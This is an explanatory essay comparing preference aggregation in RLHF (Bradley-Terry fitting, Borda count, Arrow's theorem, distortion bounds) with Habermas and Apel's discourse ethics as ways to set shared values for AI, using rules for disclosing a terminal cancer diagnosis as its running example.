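# Deliberation and preference aggregation as ways to specify shared values for AI systems

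## What does it mean to specify shared values for an AI system?

Value specification means deciding and stating which norms an AI system should follow, before or during its training. A norm is a rule about what anyone in a given situation must, may or must not do. Few people would dispute the norm "Do not give a stranger a user's home address", but other norms divide the people they affect, often along religious, political or cultural lines. A company that offers one assistant in many countries still has to decide how it behaves. One way to decide is preference aggregation, which uses a fixed rule to combine many people's rankings, ratings or votes into one result. Another is deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons and may change their views before a decision. The most developed theory of deliberation is the discourse ethics of the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto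 Apel, who count a norm as valid only if everyone affected could accept it in argument.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on the published rules for its models, argues that even a capable model needs more than an instruction like "be helpful and safe" to handle contested matters. Intelligence can replace detailed rules where success has an objective test, as in mathematics, but it does not determine which trade-off between values to make. OpenAI adds that detailed rules also help because an assistant sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation.

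An AI assistant has to reply even when no norm has been stated for the situation. Suppose a user pastes in a pathology report showing that a cancer has spread and asks what it means. The reply will either mention the spread or leave it out. If the developer has written no rule, the outcome depends on patterns the model picked up in training, which act as a norm that nobody deliberately chose and nobody can look up. For this reason, OpenAI's rules include a large set of defaults, "best guess" behaviour for cases where neither the user nor the developer of the product has stated a preference. Users can override many of these defaults, but someone who doesn't know there is an alternative gets the default.

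A developer who has the system learn its values from human conduct still has to choose which values it learns. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that the developer must decide whose conduct goes into the data and whether to exclude people who behave monstrously. Even a complete record would show only what people do and believe, and they could be mistaken. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find a fair way to select principles for people who will go on disagreeing, rather than to find the true moral theory.

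### Two routes into a model

Values enter a language model partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a score that predicts what raters would like, then train the model to give answers that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this assumes a numerical reward can represent human preferences well enough for a system to optimise it. A model can also learn a norm that nobody has formulated. For example, if raters tend to mark down replies that state a bad prognosis bluntly, the model will learn to soften such news or omit it.

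The other route is a constitution, a written set of principles that developers use to train or guide a model. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the AI company Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude and describe the document as the final authority on those intentions. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Because the rankings are based on principles already written down, outsiders can at least object to specific wording.

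A written text still leaves a lot to interpretation. Askell and colleagues generally favour cultivated judgement over strict rules, and they expect their document to be unclear or even contradictory in places. How the model responds to a frightened patient then depends on how training turns broad words into particular replies. Someone also has to decide who writes the text. OpenAI reports that dozens of its staff have contributed text to its rules and that a group of internal stakeholders approves the final version, with public feedback as one input.

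### Preferences, interests, values and norms

Discussions of "human values" in AI tend to conflate preferences, interests, values and norms, and the differences matter once people disagree. A seventy-year-old woman waiting for a scan result, for example, has a preference if she ranks one option above another, such as hearing the news from her son over reading it on a screen. She has an interest in whatever is good for her, such as effective pain relief, whether or not she currently wants it. Her values are her beliefs about what is good and worth promoting, which might include candour or family harmony. A norm is a rule about what everyone in a given position should do, including people who do not share her preferences or values.

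Preferences are weak evidence of people's interests and values. Gabriel lists three problems with preferences: people want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and people with few opportunities learn to want less than they are entitled to. Askell and colleagues address part of this by asking Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate desires.

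Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that common training methods also conflate what a person prefers all things considered with that person's judgement under a specific norm. For example, a rater may prefer a comforting answer but think that a medical assistant ought not to give it, and a single click cannot record both the preference and the judgement.

### What aggregation and deliberation each produce

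Aggregation combines the preferences people report into a single ranking, score or winner. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how rules for combining individual preferences or judgments behave. Aggregation can lose important information. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where nurses learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for the patient, while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Pooling the two professions' preferences may hide this difference, which the designer of a hospital system would need to know about.

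In deliberation, participants give claims and the reasons for them. They may end with a norm they accept and their grounds for accepting it, a narrower disagreement than the one they began with, or nothing usable. Deliberation and preference aggregation are often combined, as when a citizens' panel argues for a weekend and then votes. Deliberation also differs from bargaining. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate and agree on standards suited to each system's social role, but a negotiated agreement can reflect who was able to leave without a deal, whereas Habermas's kind of agreement has to rest on reasons alone.

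That demand rests on the hope that argument can bring out shared interests. A shared interest, which Habermas calls a "generalizable interest", is one that everyone affected could, on reflection, endorse as deserving protection for all. The corresponding failure, false universality, is presenting a norm as valid for everyone when its content or justification depends on one group's interests or outlook. A norm can arise in one group, or be most popular there, without being falsely universal, as long as the case for it still holds once someone stops taking that group's outlook for granted.

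Wide support cannot substitute for this test. Gabriel gives the example of a society that averts violence by scapegoating an innocent person. This may serve the collective interest, and most people might endorse it, but it should have been ruled out because of the claim of the person it sacrifices. A lack of support can also mislead, since people who have adapted to deprivation may never ask for a protection they would endorse on reflection.

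### Three rules for grave news

Suppose an AI assistant that explains medical test results is given one that shows incurable cancer. Its developers are considering three rules. Under "Tell", the assistant gives the patient the full result. Under "Family", it leaves the news to the patient's relatives. Under "Ask", it first asks the patient how much they want to know and who should receive the news.

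People disagree about this. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers of the same ethnic background as the respondents described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die, and whether the decision about life support should be made mainly by the physician, the family or the patient.

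| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient the terminal prognosis | Patient decides on life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

(The paper's abstract gives 88% for African Americans on the diagnosis.) At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed about whether to tell the patient too. Ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of the answers when the researchers accounted for schooling, income, religion and other factors. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83% against 60%), which supports the researchers' interpretation that the difference is cultural.

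The study is limited because its respondents were elderly volunteers in one urban region three decades ago, and they said what a doctor should do for a hypothetical patient rather than what they would want for themselves.

The result of a majority vote would also depend on who was sampled, and it would not show whether disclosure protects something in which every patient has a stake. Across the four equally sized groups, about 54% of people favoured telling the patient a terminal prognosis. A vote would adopt "Tell", although only 35% of the Korean Americans and 48% of the Mexican Americans supported it. The researchers fixed the group sizes, and a different mix of people could have produced the opposite result.

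Near-unanimous agreement within a profession is no safer a guide to shared values. Blackhall and colleagues report that 90% of American physicians surveyed in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, and that by 1979, 97% made it their policy to do so. They note that most of the literature treats this reversal as simple progress. They see real benefits in it, but they also call belief in patient autonomy "far from universal" and warn that a doctor who insists on it against a patient's deepest values may be practising another form of "doctor knows best". In either year, physicians could easily have mistaken their profession's view for a universal rule of good medicine.

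More recent surveys make it harder to assign one view to each culture. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, questioned about 740 people at a hospital and four shopping malls in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 2019 and 2021. Some 90% wanted patients to learn their diagnosis, but only 36% of the patient group, 25% of the public and 7% of healthcare providers supported disclosing a poor prognosis. In the patient group, which seems from the paper's totals to include relatives, 43% agreed that a physician should withhold information if a family member requests it, and 51% disagreed.

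Much of the disagreement is between people in different roles. In *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019) surveyed 250 patients and 250 family caregivers at a cancer hospital in India, and tried to draw them from separate families. They found that 81% of patients supported fully disclosing the illness's name to the patient, compared with 34% of caregivers. For expected length of survival, 73% of patients and 9% of caregivers supported full disclosure. The true gap is uncertain because some families kept patients out of the study, so it probably missed the patients whose relatives shield them most closely.

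The same person can hold both positions. Lou and Liu (2022), in a conference abstract also called *To Tell or Not to Tell*, classed half of 571 older adults in Shanghai as "contradictory" because they wanted to know their own diagnosis but would conceal a loved one's. Basheikh (2021), in *Preferences of the Saudi Population in Breaking Bad Medical News*, found a similar but weaker pattern among 500 patients and companions at a hospital in Jeddah, where 82% would want to know if they had an incurable disease and 69% would tell a relative who had one.

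A developer who consulted the public about an AI system but spoke mainly to relatives would hear a strong case for "Family" and might record it as the view of a culture, even though most patients in the same waiting room would have said something else. False universality can arise within a community as well as between communities. Some families also follow "Family" in practice, whatever patients think of it. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, a study based on the accounts of 41 relatives of cancer patients in China, describes families who decide together, negotiate with clinicians and break the news themselves.

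Blackhall and colleagues suggest that physicians ask patients whether they want to be informed and take part in decisions, or would rather have their family handle such matters. They defend this as a broader view of autonomy, but someone who believes that relatives should carry the burden may see it as a gentler form of the old model, since the sick person still has to choose. The question also suggests that the news is bad, because few people ask how much you want to know about good news. An AI assistant faces a further problem because it may not know whether the patient or a daughter is typing.

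"Ask" might therefore protect an interest everyone shares in having a say over what they learn about their own death, or it might express the outlook of people who prize individual choice. Counting answers will not show which reading is right. The Indian caregivers feared that the truth would take away patients' hope, while the patients wanted to plan for their families. The researchers interviewed the two groups separately, so neither had to respond to the other's concerns.

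The first part of the problem is whether people deliberating in such an exchange can tell shared interests from group outlooks when they bring their own outlooks with them. The second is whether a procedure for AI can use ratings and written principles to carry the result into a model's behaviour without turning it back into one group's view.

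## What does preference aggregation do, and what does it leave out?

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI companies use RLHF, so all of them aggregate preferences, whether or not they describe it that way. The method's designers had in mind a single typical user whose choices are a little noisy. When raters disagree because their values differ, the same calculation settles the disagreement by a rule that few of the people involved chose or even noticed.

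The rule comes from the step that turns raters' choices into scores. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It sets the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b at the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

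A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. When the developer then trains the language model to produce replies with a high r, a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model is trained on the replies and the choices, but not on who made each choice or what standard they used. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context" and prove that when choices depend on it, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count. Under this eighteenth-century voting rule, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give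 each option any number. The underlying equation is older than AI training, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer mixes two standards. They used an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons favour the more helpful and honest reply and half favour the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, then had them score pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, and the model trained on the helpfulness half did so in 52.4%. The model trained on the combined data did so in 25.1%, a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness that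 nobody had chosen.

### A vote on grave news

To see what this kind of pooling does, suppose that 100 people rank the three rules for an assistant that reads test results. Of the 100, 55 rank Tell first, then Ask, then Family. The other 45 rank them in the reverse order.

| | Head-to-head votes | Borda points | Fitted reward | People who rank it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | beats Ask 55–45, beats Family 55–45 | 110 | +0.13 | 45 |
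| Ask | loses to Tell, beats Family 55–45 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Family | loses to both | 90 | −0.13 | 55 |

Tell wins every majority vote and also has the highest Borda count. Suppose the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of options. The Bradley-Terry fit then has to match each option's average win rate. By symmetry, the reward gap between Tell and Ask equals the gap between Ask and Family. With a gap of about 0.13, the model predicts that 53.3% of people prefer Tell to Ask and 56.7% prefer Tell to Family, which averages to Tell's true win rate of 55%.

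The last step of training can make a gap as small as 0.13 decisive. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the model's original chance of giving a reply by e raised to the reward times a strength setting. If the three replies start out equally likely, the model gives Tell 38% of the time at a strength of 1, 75% at a strength of 10, and 99.9% at a strength of 50. A population that splits 55 to 45 can therefore get an assistant that almost never does what the minority wanted. Some developers go further and keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, so the data contains no record of the minority's choices.

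One cautious rule would change the winner to Ask. It compares options by the lowest place anyone gives them, and nobody ranks Ask last. The rankings don't show whether Ask is a good compromise, though, because they leave out how people feel about their second choice. The 45 may find Ask nearly as good as Family, or nearly as bad as Tell.

The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a second version of Ask with clumsier wording, and all 100 people rank it just below the original. Ask then gains a point from each person for ranking above the clumsy version. The totals become 200 for Ask, 165 for Tell, 135 for Family and 100 for the clumsy version, so Ask wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the first three. Halpern and colleagues argue that this matters for language models because the candidate replies often come from a model that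 produces many paraphrases of a few answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide when two replies count as similar.

Voters can exploit the same weakness. In the original three-way vote, suppose 11 of the 45 people who favour Family pretend to prefer Ask. Ask then beats Tell by 111 points to 110, and those 11 people get their second choice instead of their last. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters in RLHF have the same incentive to misreport. To misreport effectively, a rater needs some idea of how others will vote, so organised groups are more of a worry than lone contractors.

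### Majorities that go in a circle

The 55 and the 45 at least produce a consistent majority ranking. Now suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first values candour and ranks Tell, Ask, Family. The second wants patients to choose but would rather turn to the relatives than force the news on anyone, so it ranks Ask, Family, Tell. The third wants relatives to break the news but thinks a question that hints at cancer is worse than a plain statement, so it ranks Family, Tell, Ask.

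Each group is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer Tell to Ask, two thirds prefer Ask to Family, and two thirds prefer Family to Tell. Whichever rule the developer adopts, a two-thirds majority prefers another one. The Borda count gives a three-way tie, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward, so training on that reward would leave the choice as the model's earlier training had set it. The maximal lotteries voting rule would instead pick at random, giving each option a one-third chance. This treats the groups evenly, but an assistant following it would, by chance, withhold one patient's diagnosis and tell the next patient theirs. Discussion before the vote may make such cycles less common, but no way of counting the ballots will remove this one.

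The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that the difficulty is general. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of voters. Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
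- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of other options. Arrow called this "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's, meets all four conditions. Majority voting breaks the second condition in the example with three groups. The Borda count breaks the fourth in the example with the clumsy wording, because adding the new option reversed the order of Tell and Ask.

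The theorem concerns what a rule does across every possible set of rankings, so it does not show, as people sometimes think, that no vote can be fair. Many real populations, like the 55 and the 45, never produce a cycle, and majority voting avoids the problem when there are only two options. Arrow's conditions also limit the input to rankings, so the theorem does not cover rules that use ratings comparable between people. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson that a rule has to relax the fourth condition, as many reasonable rules do.

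The theorem undermines a developer's claim to have simply measured what the public wants, because the result depends partly on the voting rule and the list of options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

### Choosing the rule in the open

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately, since RLHF already uses one. Their paper, which came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, sets out the decisions that companies now tend to make by default: who gives feedback, in what form, about which options, and how to combine it. They say the same questions arise for a written constitution. Companies have often recruited raters through online labour markets. Conitzer and colleagues would instead select a representative sample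 of the people an AI system will affect, borrowing from research on citizens' assemblies. They expect this to make the system fairer, because more people have a say, and more accurate on factual matters, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They also expect more people to accept the result.

These expectations are reasonable, but the paper does not test them. It does give developers a way to compare rules. They can list properties that any decent rule should have, which social choice theorists call axioms, and check which rules have them.

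Ge, Halpern and colleagues applied this method to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). One of their axioms is Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers a to b, a should get the higher reward. Another is pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, and the reward model can express that ranking, the model should produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features, so the model can score b above a even when every rater prefers a.

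This can happen, even though the Borda count always respects unanimity, because the model is restricted to one set of weights. Suppose everyone prefers a reply that ends with a nurse's phone number to the same reply without it. If the model represents the number mainly as extra length, and raters in thousands of other comparisons preferred shorter replies, fitting will give length a negative weight, and the reply with the phone number will score lower. A model that has to generalise from a few comparisons to millions of new replies can't avoid sharing weights in some way.

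Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms, so the failure lies in a particular training method rather than in aggregation itself. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing systems. Real reward models are usually more flexible than a weighted sum, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the unanimity failure to richer models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits the same pair with showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry calculation can restore both properties. These proofs show that the failure can happen but don't estimate how common it is.

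### How far the result can fall below average welfare

Another way to judge a rule is by how well off it leaves people on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the classic justification for this measure, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society both have preferences between risky prospects that meet the standard conditions of rational choice. If society's preferences also treat everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, it must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

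Comparisons don't give enough information to find that sum, because they leave out how strongly people care. Suppose each of the 100 people rates the three rules between 0 and 1. The 55 care only mildly and give Tell 0.6, Ask 0.5 and Family 0.4, while the 45 care a great deal and give Family 1, Ask 0.9 and Tell 0. The averages are 0.33 for Tell, 0.68 for Ask and 0.67 for Family, so Tell wins every majority vote but scores less than half as much as Ask. Now suppose everyone keeps the same ranking, but the 55 care a great deal and give Tell 1, Ask 0.5 and Family 0, while the 45 care only mildly and give Family 0.6, Ask 0.5 and Tell 0.4. Tell then has the highest average, at 0.73, compared with 0.5 for Ask and 0.27 for Family.

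In a higher-stakes example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income American students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which saves most users a few seconds but may mean that a poorer student misses the chance to go to college. The researchers add that a system that gives extra weight to strong feelings could end up catering to extremists.

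Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume each person chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, where β describes how reliably people pick the option they like better.

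If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) when there are many options. For a β of 5, this bound is about 2.5, so the result could deliver only 40% of the achievable average. The proof uses a small minority who value one option far above the rest and a large majority who mildly prefer the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so the data don't reveal which option the minority needs.

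When the model is free to move far from its earlier behaviour, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice this minimum for large β. When a penalty keeps the model closer to that behaviour, Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum in both settings. Instead of using a single reward score, it looks for a model whose replies would be preferred, on average, at least half the time over those of any other model within the permitted range.

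Later work makes the exponential result less alarming. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the replies raters compare and the replies the model would have given before RLHF. Without that mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They conclude that RLHF does not usually fail simply because users differ.

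A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that lets the model's behaviour vary with a user's known group memberships and protects every listed group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is an easy test because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. A medical assistant that used the same approach might learn to apply Family to Korean American patients, although a sizeable minority of the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey wanted doctors to tell the patient.

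### Rankings without reasons

All of these results take preferences as given and concern how faithfully a method serves them. The main objection to aggregation as a source of shared values is that a ranking doesn't include the reasons behind it. The 55 might rank Tell first because a dying person needs time to settle their affairs and say goodbye, a reason the 45 could recognise as applying to their own parents. They might also rank it first because they grew up where doctors speak bluntly and have never thought about it. The ballots, the Borda count and the fitted rewards would be the same in both cases, but in the first there is some evidence of a shared interest, while in the second the developer would be turning a local habit into a rule for everyone.

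More data of the same kind would not show why people prefer Tell. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer it, and a global sample would show whether the preference is widespread.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related argument that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values. Concepts such as cruelty and candour both describe conduct and evaluate it, so a person who calls a reply cruel is saying more than that they would prefer another one. They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them. A rater torn between an honest reply and a merciful one may think neither is better, without thinking they are equally good. The rater must still pick one, and the reward model treats that choice like any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject aggregated preferences as the target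 for AI and favour norms that suit each system's social role.

The first part of the criticism is hard to answer within RLHF as it stands. The second is less damaging in practice, because a developer has to pick some behaviour even when the values at stake have no common scale. A group would also have to pick one, even after long deliberation.

An obvious fix is to collect and aggregate people's reasons as well. Conitzer and colleagues mention a known problem with this: voting on connected judgments can produce a logically inconsistent set. Suppose everyone agrees that the assistant should give patients the news if, and only if, patients want to know and the news will do them no serious harm. One third of people accept both claims. Another third think patients want to know but the news will seriously harm them. The last third think the news is harmless but unwanted. Two thirds therefore accept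 each claim, but two thirds also reject the conclusion that the assistant should tell patients. The developer must then decide whether to follow the votes on the reasons or on the conclusion, and the votes can't settle that. Free-text opinions contain more information than votes, but somebody still has to judge which of the reasons in them are good.

A more modest fix is to detect disagreement and have people look into it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The replies themselves explained much less of the variation in scores on the mixed Anthropic data than on either half alone, so the method detected the clash without knowing which standard any rater had used. Training a model on the low end of each range could also make it more cautious. In one version, the rate of preferring harmful replies fell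 from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. People would still have to work out what the raters disagree about, because the method only detects that they disagree.

### The case for counting

Aggregation has the advantage of counting all participants equally. A retired cleaner's ranking of Tell, Ask and Family has the same weight as a bioethicist's, and she doesn't have to defend it to strangers or phrase it in terms a committee would respect. People often have good reasons that they can't articulate, so requiring them to state their reasons would favour the educated and the confident. Aggregation leaves out anyone the developer doesn't ask, as the Pell Grant example shows, but so does deliberation, which usually involves far fewer people.

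Outsiders can also check a count. Anyone with the ballots and the rule can repeat the calculation, try a different rule, or see how much the result depends on one group. Researchers were able to find the failures of Bradley-Terry training because it is a precise procedure they can prove theorems about. It would be much harder to prove that the chair of a meeting had summed up the discussion unfairly. Most of this advantage disappears if a company keeps its ratings secret.

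Voting with a rule for breaking ties always produces a decision by a known date, which ends a dispute or at least suspends it. Deliberation may run out of time with people no closer to agreement, and the assistant will still have to answer a patient who uploads a scan that evening. The 45 who lose the vote have no reason to think that Tell is right, but they may accept it as the outcome of a fair procedure and campaign to change it next year. How much weight the fairness of the procedure deserves depends on what they stand to lose. Losing a vote about the assistant's tone is easier to live with than losing one that lets your mother learn from a screen that she is dying.

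A developer can use rights to limit those losses by removing, before any vote, options that no majority should be able to impose. This deals with Gabriel's case of the innocent scapegoat, since sacrificing one person would not be an option. In the medical case, the developer might rule out any version of Family in which the assistant tells a patient who asks directly that the scan was clear. A majority's mistake or prejudice could then do less harm. Constitutional democracies work in roughly this way, since courts can strike down some laws, and few people think this makes elections worthless.

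With such limits in place, counting preferences is a good way to settle many questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as how long its answers should be or whether it should open with a summary. On these matters, a majority preference is a reason to follow it. But if people vote on the limits, a majority can remove them, and if the developer writes them, they may express the developer's own outlook. A son who believes that lying to his dying mother is an act of love will ask why honesty is on the list of protected rights and his duty to her is not. Knowing that most people disagree with him doesn't give him a reason he could accept.

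## How does discourse ethics test whether a norm serves everyone?

Habermas and Apel tried to work out what reasons that son could accept. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, begins with people who still argue about right and wrong but no longer share the religion or tradition that once settled such arguments. They don't want to fight, and they want more than a truce. They try to agree on what makes a good life but can't. They still share the practice of arguing, so Habermas looks there for a standard that none of them could dismiss as somebody else's creed.

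Much of this idea came from Apel, Habermas's friend and frequent collaborator. As Zurn recounts in *Jürgen Habermas*, Apel introduced him to the American pragmatists, including Charles Sanders Peirce, who linked truth to agreement among inquirers. Apel extended this link to ethics, holding that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted certain obligations to other people. In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he imagines a speaker who asserts, as a truth, that he need not grant equal rights to everyone who could join the argument. By asserting this, the speaker invites those people to judge his claim on its merits, and so already treats them as having the equal standing he denies. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction. A simpler example is "It is raining but I don't believe it", where both halves could be true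 but nobody can sincerely assert them together.

Apel thinks such contradictions give ethics an ultimate foundation. Habermas uses them more modestly, to identify the rules of argument, and denies that any moral norm follows directly from those rules.

### The two principles

A practical discourse, in Habermas's vocabulary, is an argument about a disputed norm that aims at agreement resting on reasons alone. His discourse principle, (D), states that only norms that everyone affected could accept as participants in a practical discourse are valid. (D) sets a condition without explaining how to find out whether a norm meets it. For moral norms, Habermas adds the universalization principle, (U). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives two versions, which amount to the following:

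- **1983:** A valid norm is one whose general observance has effects on each person's interests that everyone affected can accept, side effects included, and can prefer to the effects of the known alternatives.
- **1996:** A norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept what its general observance would foreseeably do to the interests and value-orientations of each individual.

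The later version of (U) drops the comparison with alternatives and adds "value-orientations". Between the two versions, Habermas widened (D) to cover every norm of action, including laws, which left (U) as the specifically moral principle.

People bring "interests and value-orientations" to the discussion. Habermas mentions both so that the discussion does not push aside any particular person's or group's worldview. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that this does not put values on a par with interests. Values matter because people understand their interests through them. Two dying patients may share an interest in a peaceful death, but one may find peace in having said goodbye and the other in never having known they were dying. If the group discussed only "interests", it could adopt one of these meanings without noticing.

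The phrase "of each" rules out averaging. Under (U), the person who bears a loss must be able to accept it, however much others gain, so no total benefit would justify sacrificing the innocent scapegoat in Gabriel's example.

"Jointly" is harder to define. It requires participants to examine the norm from one another's positions, not just to have private grounds for accepting it. Habermas expects this to change how they describe themselves as well as others. A daughter might begin by saying of her mother, "I couldn't bear to see her frightened." For this to count as a reason for everyone, including people who have never met her mother, she has to turn it into something like "Nobody should have to take in news like that alone."

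The word "foreseeably" makes the test feasible, because participants need to consider only the typical situations they can anticipate. They leave unusual cases to what Habermas calls discourses of application.

### What people presuppose when they argue

Habermas names four presuppositions that people have to make if they want to convince one another by argument:

- **No exclusion.** Anyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part. Otherwise a norm might look acceptable only because the people with objections were absent.
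- **An equal chance to speak.** All participants have the same opportunity to contribute. Habermas thinks that, together with inclusion, this allows only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values to influence the outcome.
- **Sincerity.** Participants mean what they say. If a hospital defends a rule as kindness when it really wants to save staff time, people who agree have not accepted the actual reason for it.
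- **No coercion.** Neither outside threats nor internal pressures, such as fear of contradicting a doctor, decide whether people say yes or no.

No actual discussion fully meets these conditions. People who treat a discussion's result as valid have to assume that the discussion came close enough to meeting them, and evidence of a violation gives them grounds to reopen the question. In the Indian hospital survey, for example, some families kept patients out of the study. If families kept patients out of a practical discourse about "Family", supporters of that rule could not conclude from the resulting agreement that patients accept it.

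Even a well-run discussion can reach the wrong conclusion, because the participants may overlook an objection that somebody raises later. Habermas compares moral rightness to truth because people defend claims about both with reasons and can be mistaken about either. But while a tumour's size doesn't depend on what radiologists conclude, he thinks a norm is valid partly because the people it binds could recognise it as deserving their acceptance.

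### Moral, ethical and pragmatic questions

(U) applies only to moral questions, which concern what is equally good for all. One example is what anyone who holds another person's test result may reveal or conceal. Habermas reserves the word "ethical" for questions about what a good life is for me or for us, such as whether I want to know that I am dying, or what honesty means in a family like ours. Pragmatic questions concern the best means to a given goal, such as how to word a prognosis so that patients understand it.

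Pragmatic advice matters only to people who have the goal it serves. An ethical answer can be right for one person or community and wrong for another. A moral norm binds everyone and limits ethical choices, so nobody can justify becoming a serial killer by showing that it suits their character.

The same dispute can raise all three kinds of question, so a norm's wording does not show which kind it answers. "Families should bear bad news together" may be excellent guidance for people who share a way of life but fail as a rule about what anyone may do to anyone else. When a norm fails (U), people can look for a more general norm that they could all accept, or treat the matter as ethical and let individuals and communities reach different answers. Habermas expects few norms to pass. A developer could use the distinction between moral and ethical questions to separate the limits that no user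 may switch off from the defaults that users may change.

### Agreements and bargains

Everyone can also agree to a norm without anyone being convinced that it is right. To satisfy (D), people must reach what Habermas calls an *Einverständnis*, an agreement they accept because reasons convince them, rather than a *Vereinbarung*, a contract that each party signs for its own advantage.

Apel illustrates the difference with a mafia whose rival factions negotiate rules so that they can all sell drugs undisturbed. Their procedure may produce a stable consensus, but he gives three reasons why it does not justify the rules. People who keep a deal out of self-interest have a motive to break it whenever they can escape punishment. Threats count in bargaining, so the terms reflect power as well as reasons. And the parties may gain at the expense of people outside the deal.

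In the medical case, a hospital and a patient's relatives might settle on "Family" because it spares the doctors a painful conversation and the relatives a painful scene. Both parties would benefit, but the patient would have taken no part in the agreement. Apel accepts that politicians cannot stop bargaining, since someone responsible for a group or a state can't count on opponents to follow moral rules. He wants politicians to use their power to create conditions in which argument can gradually replace bargaining.

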